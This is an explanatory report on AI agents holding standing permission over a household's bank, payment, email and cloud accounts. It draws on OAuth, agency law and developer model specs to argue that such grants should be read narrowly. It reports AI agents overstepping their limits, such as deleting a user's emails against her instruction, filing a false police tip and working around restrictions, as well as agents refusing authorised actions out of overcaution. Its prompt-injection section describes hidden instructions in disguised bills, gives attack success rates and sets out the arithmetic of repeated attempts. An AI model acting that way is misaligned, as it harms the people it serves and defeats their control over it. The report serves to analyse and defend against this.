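# Standing permission for AI agents over bank, payment, email and storage accounts, and the oversight of what they do with it

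## What does a user hand over with standing permission?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and using tools, for example to open a web page, fill in a form, send an email or make a payment. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent that pays bills or sorts a mailbox needs access to its user's accounts. Most users do not want to grant that access again for every task, so it tends to last beyond the task for which they gave it. This is standing permission, and it stays in force until it expires or the user withdraws it. A blanket grant goes further, because a single permission covers whole accounts and all their functions, and the user names no tasks or limits.

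Consumer products of this kind spread in 2026. In May, OpenAI let US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan link their bank accounts so that the chatbot could read them (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude could do much the same by early November, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026). A week later, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) described a new Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for the user. Banks were already uneasy in October, as CBS News reported in *Banks raise concerns as consumers give AI access to financial accounts*.

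For most of the internet's history, the person who held an account also operated it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of who should control agents' access to accounts, starts from the point that agents change this. The agent owns nothing and has no claim of its own against the bank or the mail provider. It uses privileges the user already has. The user is therefore lending the agent her position as a customer, and it matters how much of it she lends, what the agent may do with it, who pays if the agent oversteps, and who monitors what it does.

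The example throughout is an invented household. The woman who runs it keeps $4,000 in a current account and $20,000 in savings. She has one payment card, ten years of email, and a cloud drive that holds her tax returns and a scan of her passport. She connects an AI assistant to all of it and writes, "you have full access, handle my household admin". Its first task is to pay a $120 electricity bill.

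### Password or token

The crude way in is the user's own password. The agent types it into the bank's website, as she would, and reads the pages that come back. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) has a case of this: a customer gives an assistant her bank login and asks it to keep track of her finances, and the bank may have no way to tell the resulting sessions from her own. (FDX, the Financial Data Exchange, writes the standards behind most connections between banks and outside apps in North America.)

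*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard meant to replace password sharing, lists objections to the practice that are older than AI agents. The outside program has to store the password, typically in readable form. The user cannot limit the program to part of the account or to a period of time. She can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes the password and everything it protects. In the household, the password that lets the assistant look up a balance also lets it do anything else the bank's website offers a logged-in customer.

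People do something similar with cards when they paste the number into a conversation with the agent and tell it to stay within a budget. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, object that the budget then holds only if the model behaves reliably and resists attack. They would rather store the card with the booking service and have the service enforce a spending limit.

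The better way to give software access is with a token, a digital credential that lets it use an account without the user's password. Hardt gives the example of a printing service that needs a user's photographs. The user signs in to the photo site and approves the printing service's access, and the site issues the service its own credential, which works only for the photographs. OAuth, the framework in Hardt's standard, underlies the screen on which an app asks for access to a Google or Microsoft account.

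### How a token comes into being, and how it ends

Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* sets out the procedure for programs on a user's own computer. Applied to the household assistant and a Google mailbox, it runs like this:

1. The assistant opens Google's sign-in page in the browser and sends along a list of scopes. A scope is the part of an account, and the kinds of operation, that a credential opens: "view your email messages", for example.
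2. The user signs in on Google's page, so the assistant never handles her password. A consent window gives the assistant's name, the services it wants to reach and a summary of the scopes. She can accept one or more of them, or refuse.
3. If she accepts, Google returns a code, and the assistant exchanges the code for two tokens.
4. The assistant attaches the first, the access token, to every request it makes. Google's servers check it and serve only what the scopes cover. The access token in Google's sample response lasts 3,920 seconds, a little over an hour.
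5. When the access token lapses, the assistant presents the second, the refresh token, and receives a new access token. The user need not be present and sees no prompt.
6. The user can end the arrangement in her account settings. The assistant's developer can also end it from the other side, by sending the token back to Google for cancellation.

The one-hour lifetime in step 4 mainly limits the damage if someone steals the access token. How long the permission lasts depends on the refresh token. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft extension to the standard, notes that OAuth has no rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Many providers have since shortened them, either because indefinite access to mail or health data seemed excessive or because they want unused tokens to expire. The draft sets a separate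 time limit for each of these purposes. For example, a user might allow access for ten days while the provider requires the app to exchange its token at least every seven. An app that waits eight days then loses access, even though the user's permission has two days left.

Google's refresh tokens work until the user withdraws access or the token expires, and Google offers users a time limit only in some products. The Google forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period* quotes an older Google page on which tokens expire after six months without use, and tokens that cover Gmail also expire when the user changes her password. The six-month rule would end access for a forgotten app but not for an assistant that checks the mail every morning.

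An expiry date also limits an agent's access less than it seems to if the agent can renew its own permission. FDX describes an assistant that a customer has told to keep a bank connection active. When the consent comes up for renewal a year later, the assistant approves it. When the connected app then requests access to investment accounts too, the assistant checks the request against its understanding of the customer's goals and approves that as well. It gives both approvals without the customer seeing a screen.

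Withdrawing permission stops the flow of new data but doesn't delete what the agent has already taken. Google tells users that they may have to ask the outside company to delete the data it copied. With an agent, it can be hard even to identify what to delete. FDX gives the example of an agent that has turned six months of transactions into a persistent memory of summaries and spending patterns, which is much harder to find and erase than a row in a database.

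### Bank accounts and cards

How much a bank connection exposes depends mostly on whether it can move money. OpenAI says the link it launched in May does not let ChatGPT move money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings. The link runs through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and shows balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* notes that it does not show full account numbers. Ehsan says Claude's version also leaves out the bank password and the mortgage rate.

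Read-only access to a bank account already exposes a lot. A few years of transactions will usually reveal an employer, a clinic, a landlord and one or two political donations, and nobody can make a reader forget them. To pay the household's electricity bill, the assistant also needs a payment channel, a card or the bank password. FDX calls the line between reading data and initiating actions an "actuation boundary" and treats crossing it as the point where the stakes rise.

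Whether the user can reverse a payment depends on where the money goes. If the assistant moves $5,000 from savings to the current account by mistake, it can move the money back. If it sends the money to a stranger, the user depends on the recipient's goodwill or on the bank catching the payment in time, and with an instant transfer there is hardly any time. Card purchases are easier to reverse because merchants give refunds and card issuers have a procedure for disputed charges, though she may find it awkward to dispute an order that her own assistant placed. The assistant can also use a card to start subscriptions, which keep charging after the task is done. If the card number leaks, it stays usable until she has the card replaced.

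### Cloud storage and email

Google offers a wide scope for cloud files, which lets an app see, edit, create and delete every file in the user's Drive, and a narrow one, which covers only the files she uses with that app. Under the wide scope, an agent looking for last month's electricity statement can also open her tax returns and passport scan. Bad edits and deletions are often repairable, because storage services generally keep earlier versions and a trash folder. Disclosure usually can't be repaired. The user can replace her passport, for example, but the scan also reveals her date of birth, which she can't change.

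Mail scopes are more finely divided. Google has separate scopes for viewing messages, for sending them, for seeing only headers and labels, and for changing settings and filters. The broadest scope lets an app read, write, send and permanently delete all of a user's mail. Google advises developers to request it only if they need deletion that bypasses the trash, since narrower scopes cover everything else. A user can recover a message from the trash for a while but can't recall one that has reached someone else's inbox, and the recipient will reasonably assume it came from the user. An agent that can change filters can use them to hide certain incoming mail from the user.

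Email also matters more than the other accounts because it can give access to them. When someone forgets a password, most online services send a reset link to the address on file, and many send login codes there too, treating control of the mailbox as proof of identity. So an agent given permission only to read mail can ask a shop or an insurer for a password reset, follow the link and choose a new password, though nobody ever gave it a credential for that account. If a service puts the login code in the subject line, even the headers-only scope may be enough to log in.

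Whether an assistant with access to a mailbox can get into other accounts through password resets depends on each service's login rules. It can get into an account that relies on the mailbox alone, but not a bank account that requires confirmation in the bank's own app. Withdrawing the assistant's access to an account of the first kind does little if it can still use the mailbox. Google places read-only access to mail in its most tightly vetted class of scopes, one class above permission to send. It cites the amount of user data involved, and the risk from password resets seems to support the same classification.

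### Access, authority and approval

Everything so far concerns access, which is what the agent is technically able to read or do. Authority is what the user has allowed it to do, which may be less. Approval is narrower still, and means the user's explicit yes to one particular action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within bounds, similarly distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the operations it may carry out. It adds that permission for one step does not carry over to the next. Permission to open a document, for example, does not include authority to send it to anyone.

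On a consent screen, a user grants access through scopes, which name services and kinds of operation. Google's mail and storage scopes cannot specify a purpose or a particular task, so the user of the household assistant can allow it to "send email on your behalf" but cannot limit it to writing to the electricity company about a particular bill. More detailed tokens that could carry such limits do exist.

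A grant has a breadth (how much it covers) and a duration (how long it lasts), and users can easily get one right and the other wrong. A token that opens every account for just one hour still leaves enough time to empty the savings, while a token that shows only calendar entries can run for ten years without much harm. Standing permission refers to duration and a blanket grant to breadth, though in practice the two tend to occur together.

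General assistants have a legitimate reason to request broad access. Google advises developers to request each scope when it is needed, so that a calendar app asks for calendar access only when the user presses "Add to Calendar". A general assistant has no equivalent button, and FDX points out that its purpose depends on what the user asks, which may be budgeting today and mortgages tomorrow. FDX warns that if tokens cannot adapt to these changes, agents may fall back on passwords. This is a drawback of narrow tokens, but it is at least as good a reason to add access as tasks come up as it is to grant everything on the first day.

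The opposing consideration is least privilege, the long-standing principle in computer security that a program should have only the access its task needs. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* applies a version of this principle, telling developers whose apps handle only specific files not to request access to the whole Drive. The principle matters more for agents partly because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent mistakes them for its user's wishes. An email disguised as a bill could include a line telling the agent to forward the user's passport scan. A monitor is a person, a program or a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions or plans and can flag, pause or block them. It may catch such a step, but only if it has some information about what the user allowed.

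To pay the electricity bill, the assistant has to read one message and make one payment of $120. It has access to $24,000, two hundred times that sum, along with the card, the mailbox and every file on the drive. The user has told it to handle her household admin but has not approved any particular payment. If the current account is short on the day the bill is due, her instruction does not settle whether the assistant may draw on the savings.

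## What does a blanket grant authorise?

The household user's instruction to her assistant, "you have full access, handle my household admin", has two readings. On the broad reading, she authorises the assistant to do anything that is technically possible with her accounts. On the narrow reading, she lets it use every account, but only for what serves the tasks she sets.

### The case for each reading

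The plain words support the broad reading. She said "full" and listed no exceptions, and an adult may delegate as much of her affairs as she likes. An assistant that looks for unstated limits could overrule her. The broad reading also avoids the need to list everything an agent may do, which Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider infeasible in *Overlaying Governance*, a proposal for building delegation into access-control software. They would let an employee's assistant inherit the employee's existing rights to documents, but they also want every delegation to carry constraints and a purpose, so their proposal is much narrower than the broad reading. The broad reading is also easy to check, because a bank or a monitor can establish what a token gives access to but not what the user had in mind.

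The narrow reading gives more weight to the second half of her sentence. "Full access" describes what the assistant can reach, and "handle my household admin" describes the purpose. Giving a plumber the house key opens every room, but it doesn't permit the plumber to read the letters on the desk. The breadth of a token is also poor evidence of what she wanted, since the consent screen gave her no way to limit access to a purpose. Zhou and Zhang describe how such limits are lost when a user allows an agent to send one summary to one named person and the system turns this into a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly but never receives the limits. Reading the grant too broadly is also the worse mistake, because she may lose money or privacy that she can't get back, while reading it too narrowly leads to an unnecessary question or a slower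 task.

The trouble with the narrow reading is that someone has to decide what serves a task. Three household jobs show how hard that is.

Both readings allow the agent to pay the bill and take the steps this requires, such as finding the bill, checking the amount and choosing the card or account. The narrow reading probably also allows it to move $120 from savings to cover a shortfall, because the money stays in her name until the agent pays the bill, and she avoids a late fee.

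**Moving the savings to a better rate.** Suppose the assistant notices that another bank pays three percentage points more, or $600 a year on $20,000. On the broad reading, it may open an account there and move the money tonight. On the narrow reading, it may not, or at least not yet, because she never set that task and it is doubtful that "household admin" includes it. She may need the money for a deposit on a house next month, and the better rate may require locking it up for a year. The $600 is a good reason to tell her about the rate and let her decide.

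**Reading a medical letter.** While looking for the bill, the assistant opens an email titled "Your statement" and finds a letter from a hospital. On the broad reading of the grant, it may read the whole letter, remember it and use it later. On the narrow reading, it had a reason to open the email but should stop once it sees what the letter is. The narrow reading is harder to apply here than in the payment cases, because the assistant has to read some of the letter to find that out.

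The narrow reading gives better answers in the second and third cases, but it relies on a notion of implied permission that isn't in her sentence. Courts have had to develop such a notion for people.

### Broad mandates between people

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and many employees. Lawyers call such a person an agent and the person she acts for the principal. Here the agent is called a "representative" to avoid confusion with AI agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a standard statement of the US rules, a representative has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wishes her to act in that way, and her belief accords with what the principal has communicated to her.

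That definition contains two tests. The belief must be reasonable, and it must rest on something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a text for law students, highlights both. A sincere belief can still be unreasonable, and even a shrewd guess about the principal's interests fails the second test if nothing she communicated supports it. The household assistant's plan for the savings looks like such a guess. A message from her saying "tell me when you see a better rate" would support telling her, while "move it when you see a better rate" would support the transfer.

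The moment of action matters because authority can lapse without anyone withdrawing it. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the representative should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the household user sells her holiday cottage, a sensible representative stops paying for its electricity without waiting for instructions, but the sale does not invalidate a token that allows those payments.

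Implied authority covers acts that an instruction doesn't mention but that are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the representative reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair a customer's brakes. The mechanic can use a half-inch socket without specific permission, but plainly has no authority to set up a research laboratory for new braking technology. Whether the mechanic can order parts is less clear.

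Small incidental steps can have legal consequences. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over whether terms printed on packs of roofing shingles bound homeowners whose roofers had ordered, opened and installed the shingles. An AI assistant raises a similar question when it has to tick "I agree" on a payment page before it can pay. Accepting ordinary payment terms seems incidental to paying a bill, but agreeing to a two-year supply contract on the same page does not.

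Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* explains that a representative has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of the principal's own conduct, that the representative may act for the principal. Actual authority requires the same kind of belief, but on the part of the representative. Suppose the household user had a human bookkeeper instead. She introduces the bookkeeper to a furniture shop as the person who orders for her, and privately sets a limit of $500. If the bookkeeper orders an $800 table, the order may well bind her, because the shop didn't know about the limit. Dismissing the bookkeeper doesn't by itself end the apparent authority, which lasts as long as the shop can reasonably believe that the arrangement continues.

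So one act can be unauthorised as between principal and representative and still bind the principal to an outsider. "Did she authorise it?" may have two answers, and a monitor working for the user needs the one about actual authority. (For bank and card payments, separate rules decide who bears the loss.)

Broad authority also leaves a representative's duties of loyalty in place. She must not take a material benefit from a third party through her position, or use or pass on the principal's confidential information for her own purposes or someone else's. The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach these duties. Under the Restatement, however, the representative must deal fairly and disclose the facts that would matter to the decision, and the consent must concern a specific act, or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. "Yes to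 everything" would not meet that standard, so if the bank with the better rate paid the bookkeeper a referral fee, the bookkeeper could not defend it by pointing to the words "full access".

### What a general power of attorney leaves out

The closest legal equivalent of a blanket grant is a general power of attorney, a document in which one person (the principal) gives another (the representative) authority over her affairs, often as a precaution against illness. Many US states have adopted versions of a model statute, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which lets a principal grant authority "to do all acts that a principal could do". By default, those words allow the representative to withdraw money, open an account at a bank of the representative's choosing, borrow against the principal's belongings, and read and answer her mail, among other things. In the savings case, then, the law gives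 a human representative more authority than the narrow reading gives an agent. The representative must still follow the principal's reasonable expectations where they are known, and otherwise act in her best interest.

Some acts remain outside even this grant unless the document expressly includes them. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) and the Utah Legislature's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) both list them in section 201 of the uniform text. Without express words, a representative may not:

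- create, change or end a living trust
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, which decide who takes jointly owned property when one owner dies
- create or change a beneficiary designation, for instance on a life insurance policy
- delegate the authority to somebody else

These acts threaten the principal's property and estate plans in a way that ordinary transactions do not. Unlike a bill payment, a gift leaves her poorer with nothing in return. A change of beneficiary may stay hidden until she has died and can't object. Even where the document allows gifts, the uniform act limits the amount per recipient unless the principal sets a different limit. It also bars a representative who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant from using the power to give herself an interest in the principal's property, unless the document allows it.

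*Don't Get Burned*, an article on estate planning in Colorado, calls these acts "hot powers" and describes situations in which a principal may want to authorise some of them. The law allows this if she names the act, and having to name it makes it more likely that she has thought about it.

Maine has added authority over the content of the principal's electronic communications to the list of powers that need an express grant, according to the text on FindLaw. A representative in Maine who holds a general power therefore cannot rely on its general wording alone to read the principal's email. This bears directly on AI assistants, because a mailbox is among the first things most of them connect to.

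Developers could use this method without adopting the law itself. "Full access" could cover ordinary payments and routine correspondence by default, but the user's grant would have to specifically mention gifts, large payments to new payees, changes to account recovery settings and handing the job to another agent before it covered them.

### Where the comparison with software breaks

An AI assistant is most like a human representative when it interprets instructions. Both get a short instruction, meet situations that nobody foresaw, and have to work out what the person instructing them wanted. A language model can also identify the message from which it inferred that the user wanted a transfer. A reviewer can then ask whether a reasonable person with the same messages would have drawn the same conclusion, without having to settle whether software has beliefs.

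The comparison with a power of attorney fails on legal status. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the representative consents to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software is not a person in this sense, so it can't consent or owe anybody loyalty. A human representative who misuses a power of attorney may have to restore what the principal lost and repay legal costs taken from the principal's property. This liability gives the representative a reason to be careful and the principal someone to sue. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the user has to seek compensation from its developer or the bank, or bear the loss herself.

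In practice, a broad grant also meets more resistance when the representative is a person than when it is an AI agent. A bank that receives a notarised power of attorney can ask for a sworn statement about the facts or a lawyer's opinion, and the uniform act gives it up to seven business days to accept the document or make such a request. It may refuse if it believes in good faith that the representative lacks authority for the act. When an AI agent presents a token, a server checks the scope and answers almost at once. Broad wording is tolerable between people partly because a clerk may object, so the same wording should probably be read more narrowly when the grant is to software.

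Because of these differences, Ibrahim and Li model delegation on contracts, as a set of terms that software evaluates at each request. One agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets, and another to read an employee's mailbox only while operating inside the company network. This avoids arguments over what an agent could reasonably believe, at least where the user has stated her terms. The household user stated almost none, so the assistant has to rely on its own judgment and what its developer has taught it.

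### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes its guidance on how its models should behave in its Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an earlier explanation, applies the same idea to agents. They should fill in missing details on their own, which is roughly implied authority, but carefully control side effects in the world.

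The details favour the narrow reading. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and reports an extended discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. The model should check with the user if she might not endorse her request on reflection, or if a new opportunity comes up that she might want. The better savings rate is such an opportunity, so the assistant should tell her about it and leave the money where it is. OpenAI says the model may help her think the matter through, but even if it expects her to agree, it should not treat that forecast as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

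One change points the other way, because users can now override the rule on controlling side effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, listed control of side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. Control of side effects was then a root-level rule, which users could not override, and it is now a user-level rule. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also passes on an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. The override still has to be explicit, and it would be a stretch to read "you have full access" as one, since it doesn't mention side effects.

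The new version also covers private information. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT she is pregnant and, in another conversation, asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant for a meal. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy, even though it may well be the reason for the change, because a request to write to her colleagues is not permission to tell them about it.

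All of this describes intended behaviour. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A user therefore can't assume that an assistant will ask about the savings, even though the Spec instructs it to.

A central idea in Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), is that authority depends on who gives the instruction. The chapter *Understanding Principals* names three main types of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Each warrants a different kind of trust, and Anthropic has the highest authority. A user who grants full access therefore can't lift a limit that Anthropic has set. Someone who emails her doesn't become a principal just because Claude has read the message.

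### Information is not permission

An assistant that does household admin has to let what it reads affect what it does. To pay a bill, for example, it needs to use the amount, $120, and the due date, Friday. Zhou and Zhang explain that this can be safe because information an agent finds during a task can inform a decision without granting any authority.

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has to send a report to an approved partner contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, so the agent sends her the report. A document that the agent retrieves along the way asks it to copy Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory helps the agent make a choice the user has already permitted, while the document asks for a recipient the user never approved. Zhou and Zhang would have systems handle the two separately, requiring suitable evidence to settle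 a choice within a grant and a source with the proper authority to expand the grant.

In the household example, earlier bills and the electricity company's website can establish which account the company uses. An email saying that the company has "changed its bank details" looks like evidence about a permitted payee, but if it is false, the money goes to someone the user never agreed to pay. However official the email looks, the assistant should verify it with a source entitled to confirm the change. A line in the bill inviting the customer to switch to automatic payments is an offer to the user, and the assistant can pass it on.

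Restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve this problem. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" carries very little information, but it can still cause confidential data to be released. The answer should count only if the source has the authority to approve the release. If the household assistant asks the electricity company's chatbot whether to attach the passport scan to confirm the user's identity, a "yes" expresses the company's preference, but only the user can authorise sending the scan.

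A user can also delegate some of this authority in advance. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a workflow lets an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. The household user could do the same by writing "pay whatever the electricity company bills, up to $200". The bill would then determine the amount, but only because she allowed this and only up to her limit.

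Reading and sending need separate permission for the same reason. In the report example, the agent needs separate permission to read the records, to disclose them to an outside processing service, to share the draft with a reviewing agent, and to deliver the final version. Similarly, a legitimate reason to open the hospital letter does not give the assistant the right to forward it or paste it into another company's summarising tool. Whether a disclosure is proper also depends on the setting the information came from, which is the subject of the theory of contextual integrity.

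The same reasoning applies to how the assistant goes about a task. It could find the bill by searching her mail for the electricity company's name and opening the latest result. It could also upload the whole mailbox to an outside service that extracts bills. Both plans get the bill paid, and the second one really does need access to all of her mail, so a check of whether each permission is necessary for the plan would find nothing wrong. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. Among the plans π that achieve the goal well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies

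A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set available under the current grant.

If "full access" is read broadly, G contains everything her accounts can do, so this condition rules out almost no plan that uses them. The narrow reading rules out the upload. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent choosing among the remaining plans should also consider how much access and disclosure each one involves, which is a reason to prefer the search even on the broad reading. If no plan fits within the grant, the agent can propose a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user what she meant.

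## What goes wrong when an agent holds more access than it needs?

Unneeded access causes harm only when the agent misreads a request, oversteps to finish a task, or follows hidden instructions in something it reads, or when somebody steals the agent's stored credential. The first two can happen without an attacker. In all four cases, broader access lets the agent or thief do more damage, and longer-lasting access gives them more time to do it.

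### Misread requests

Users write short instructions, and the agent guesses what they leave out. Broad access lets it act on a wrong guess that narrow access would often have stopped with an error message.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark built on harmless requests, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. An overeager one also completes the cleanup, but it deletes the credentials along with the trash. A household user runs the same risk if she writes "clear out my old files" to an assistant that can delete anything on her drive.

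An agent can also get a request wrong because it has lost part of the instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working.

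Accounts differ on how much email the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database says only that the agent attempted to delete mail.

OpenClaw had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. That inbox was smaller, so the conversation presumably never grew long enough for the software to shorten it, and Yue could infer little from the test about how the agent would behave on the larger inbox. The agent also had more access than it needed, since it only had to read mail to suggest deletions. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything even after losing the instruction.

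### Overstepping to finish the task

An agent may understand a request and still meet an obstacle, such as a fee, a login page or a missing permission. It then looks for another route, and the more access it has, the more likely it is to find one. Anthropic calls this "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's definition, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given.

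Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts such behaviour into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

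Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Fortune describes a case from 18 July, when the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police more than eleven weeks later, and they found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

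An earlier Anthropic report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, says that Claude Opus 4.6 in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. According to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, had a minor bug to fix in December 2025 but deleted and recreated a live environment, which led to a 13-hour outage.

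A login page on the electricity company's website might block an AI assistant working for a household. The assistant could use its access to the user's mailbox to reset the password. That would help it complete the task the user set, though the user never agreed to a new password.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed what users have authorised. The study used 286 tasks, built from 44 documented cases, in ten fields including finance, healthcare and office work. Each task consists of an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The agent is technically able to take those actions, but it can always finish the task legitimately, and a simulated user answers if it asks. The researchers tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3)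 on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). The rate was 17.9% where the unauthorised action would do direct harm and 20.8% where it would not, which is not a significant difference. It was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the simulated user before finishing and 21.6% in runs where it did not.

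Three of the models completed about 95% of their tasks, but agents overstepped in 19.1% of all completed runs. A user who sees that her bill is no longer due has therefore learned very little about how the agent paid it. In one run, where the user wanted a target figure from the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and continued until it ran out of steps.

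Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed her authorisation in one of them. That forecast is too strong for ordinary use, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped. But they counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance, so the true rate on these tasks may be higher.

An agent can also overstep just by reading data. *OverAct* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking agent to "check my balance". The request requires one figure, but the agent may also look up other private data. The benchmark covers eight privacy-sensitive fields and compares the tools an agent calls with the smallest set that the user's words require. This makes the scoring mechanical, but *OverAct* accepts that users may want some of the calls it counts as excess.

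Agents can also be too cautious. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. So an agent might hesitate over a legitimate $120 payment and still read a file it had no reason to open.

### Hidden instructions

A prompt injection takes effect when the user asks for something ordinary and the agent, while doing it, opens an email, document or web form that contains a hidden instruction. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which to obey. If it follows the attacker's instruction, it acts with the user's access, so the attacker doesn't need the user's password or a token.

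Debenedetti and colleagues published an early test environment for such attacks, AgentDojo, in 2024. Later benchmarks borrow from its design, but newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a much larger public competition, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios had agents call tools, write code or operate a computer. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

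Both models now have successors, which may resist better. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in October, comparing 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious injection and in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures, so a user who worries only about attackers would miss a good part of the problem. The 17.6% isn't comparable with the competition's rates, since the tasks and scoring differ.

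A low success rate per attempt protects the user less if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, the attacker needs only eight. Someone who sent one disguised bill a day would reach 139 in under five months, and an assistant with standing permission may read every one of them. If its access ended with each task, it would see only the messages that arrived before the task ended. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because an email that has failed once will tend to fail again and most spammers are less skilled than the contestants whose attacks produced these rates.

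A prompt injection can leak data only if the agent has access to private data, reads content from strangers, and has some way to send data out. If it reads nothing from strangers, they can't instruct it, so any leak would have to come from its own mistake or the user's. If it has no private data, a stranger may get it to send spam but can't obtain secrets. If it has no way to send anything, a stranger may still trick it into giving a wrong answer or making a harmful deletion, but can't get the data out.

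Full access to a mailbox is enough to give an agent the whole combination. The mailbox holds private messages, anyone who knows the address can write to it, and the agent can send mail from it. The household assistant is exposed as soon as it has full access to her email. Connecting the drive adds the tax returns and the passport scan to what it could leak.

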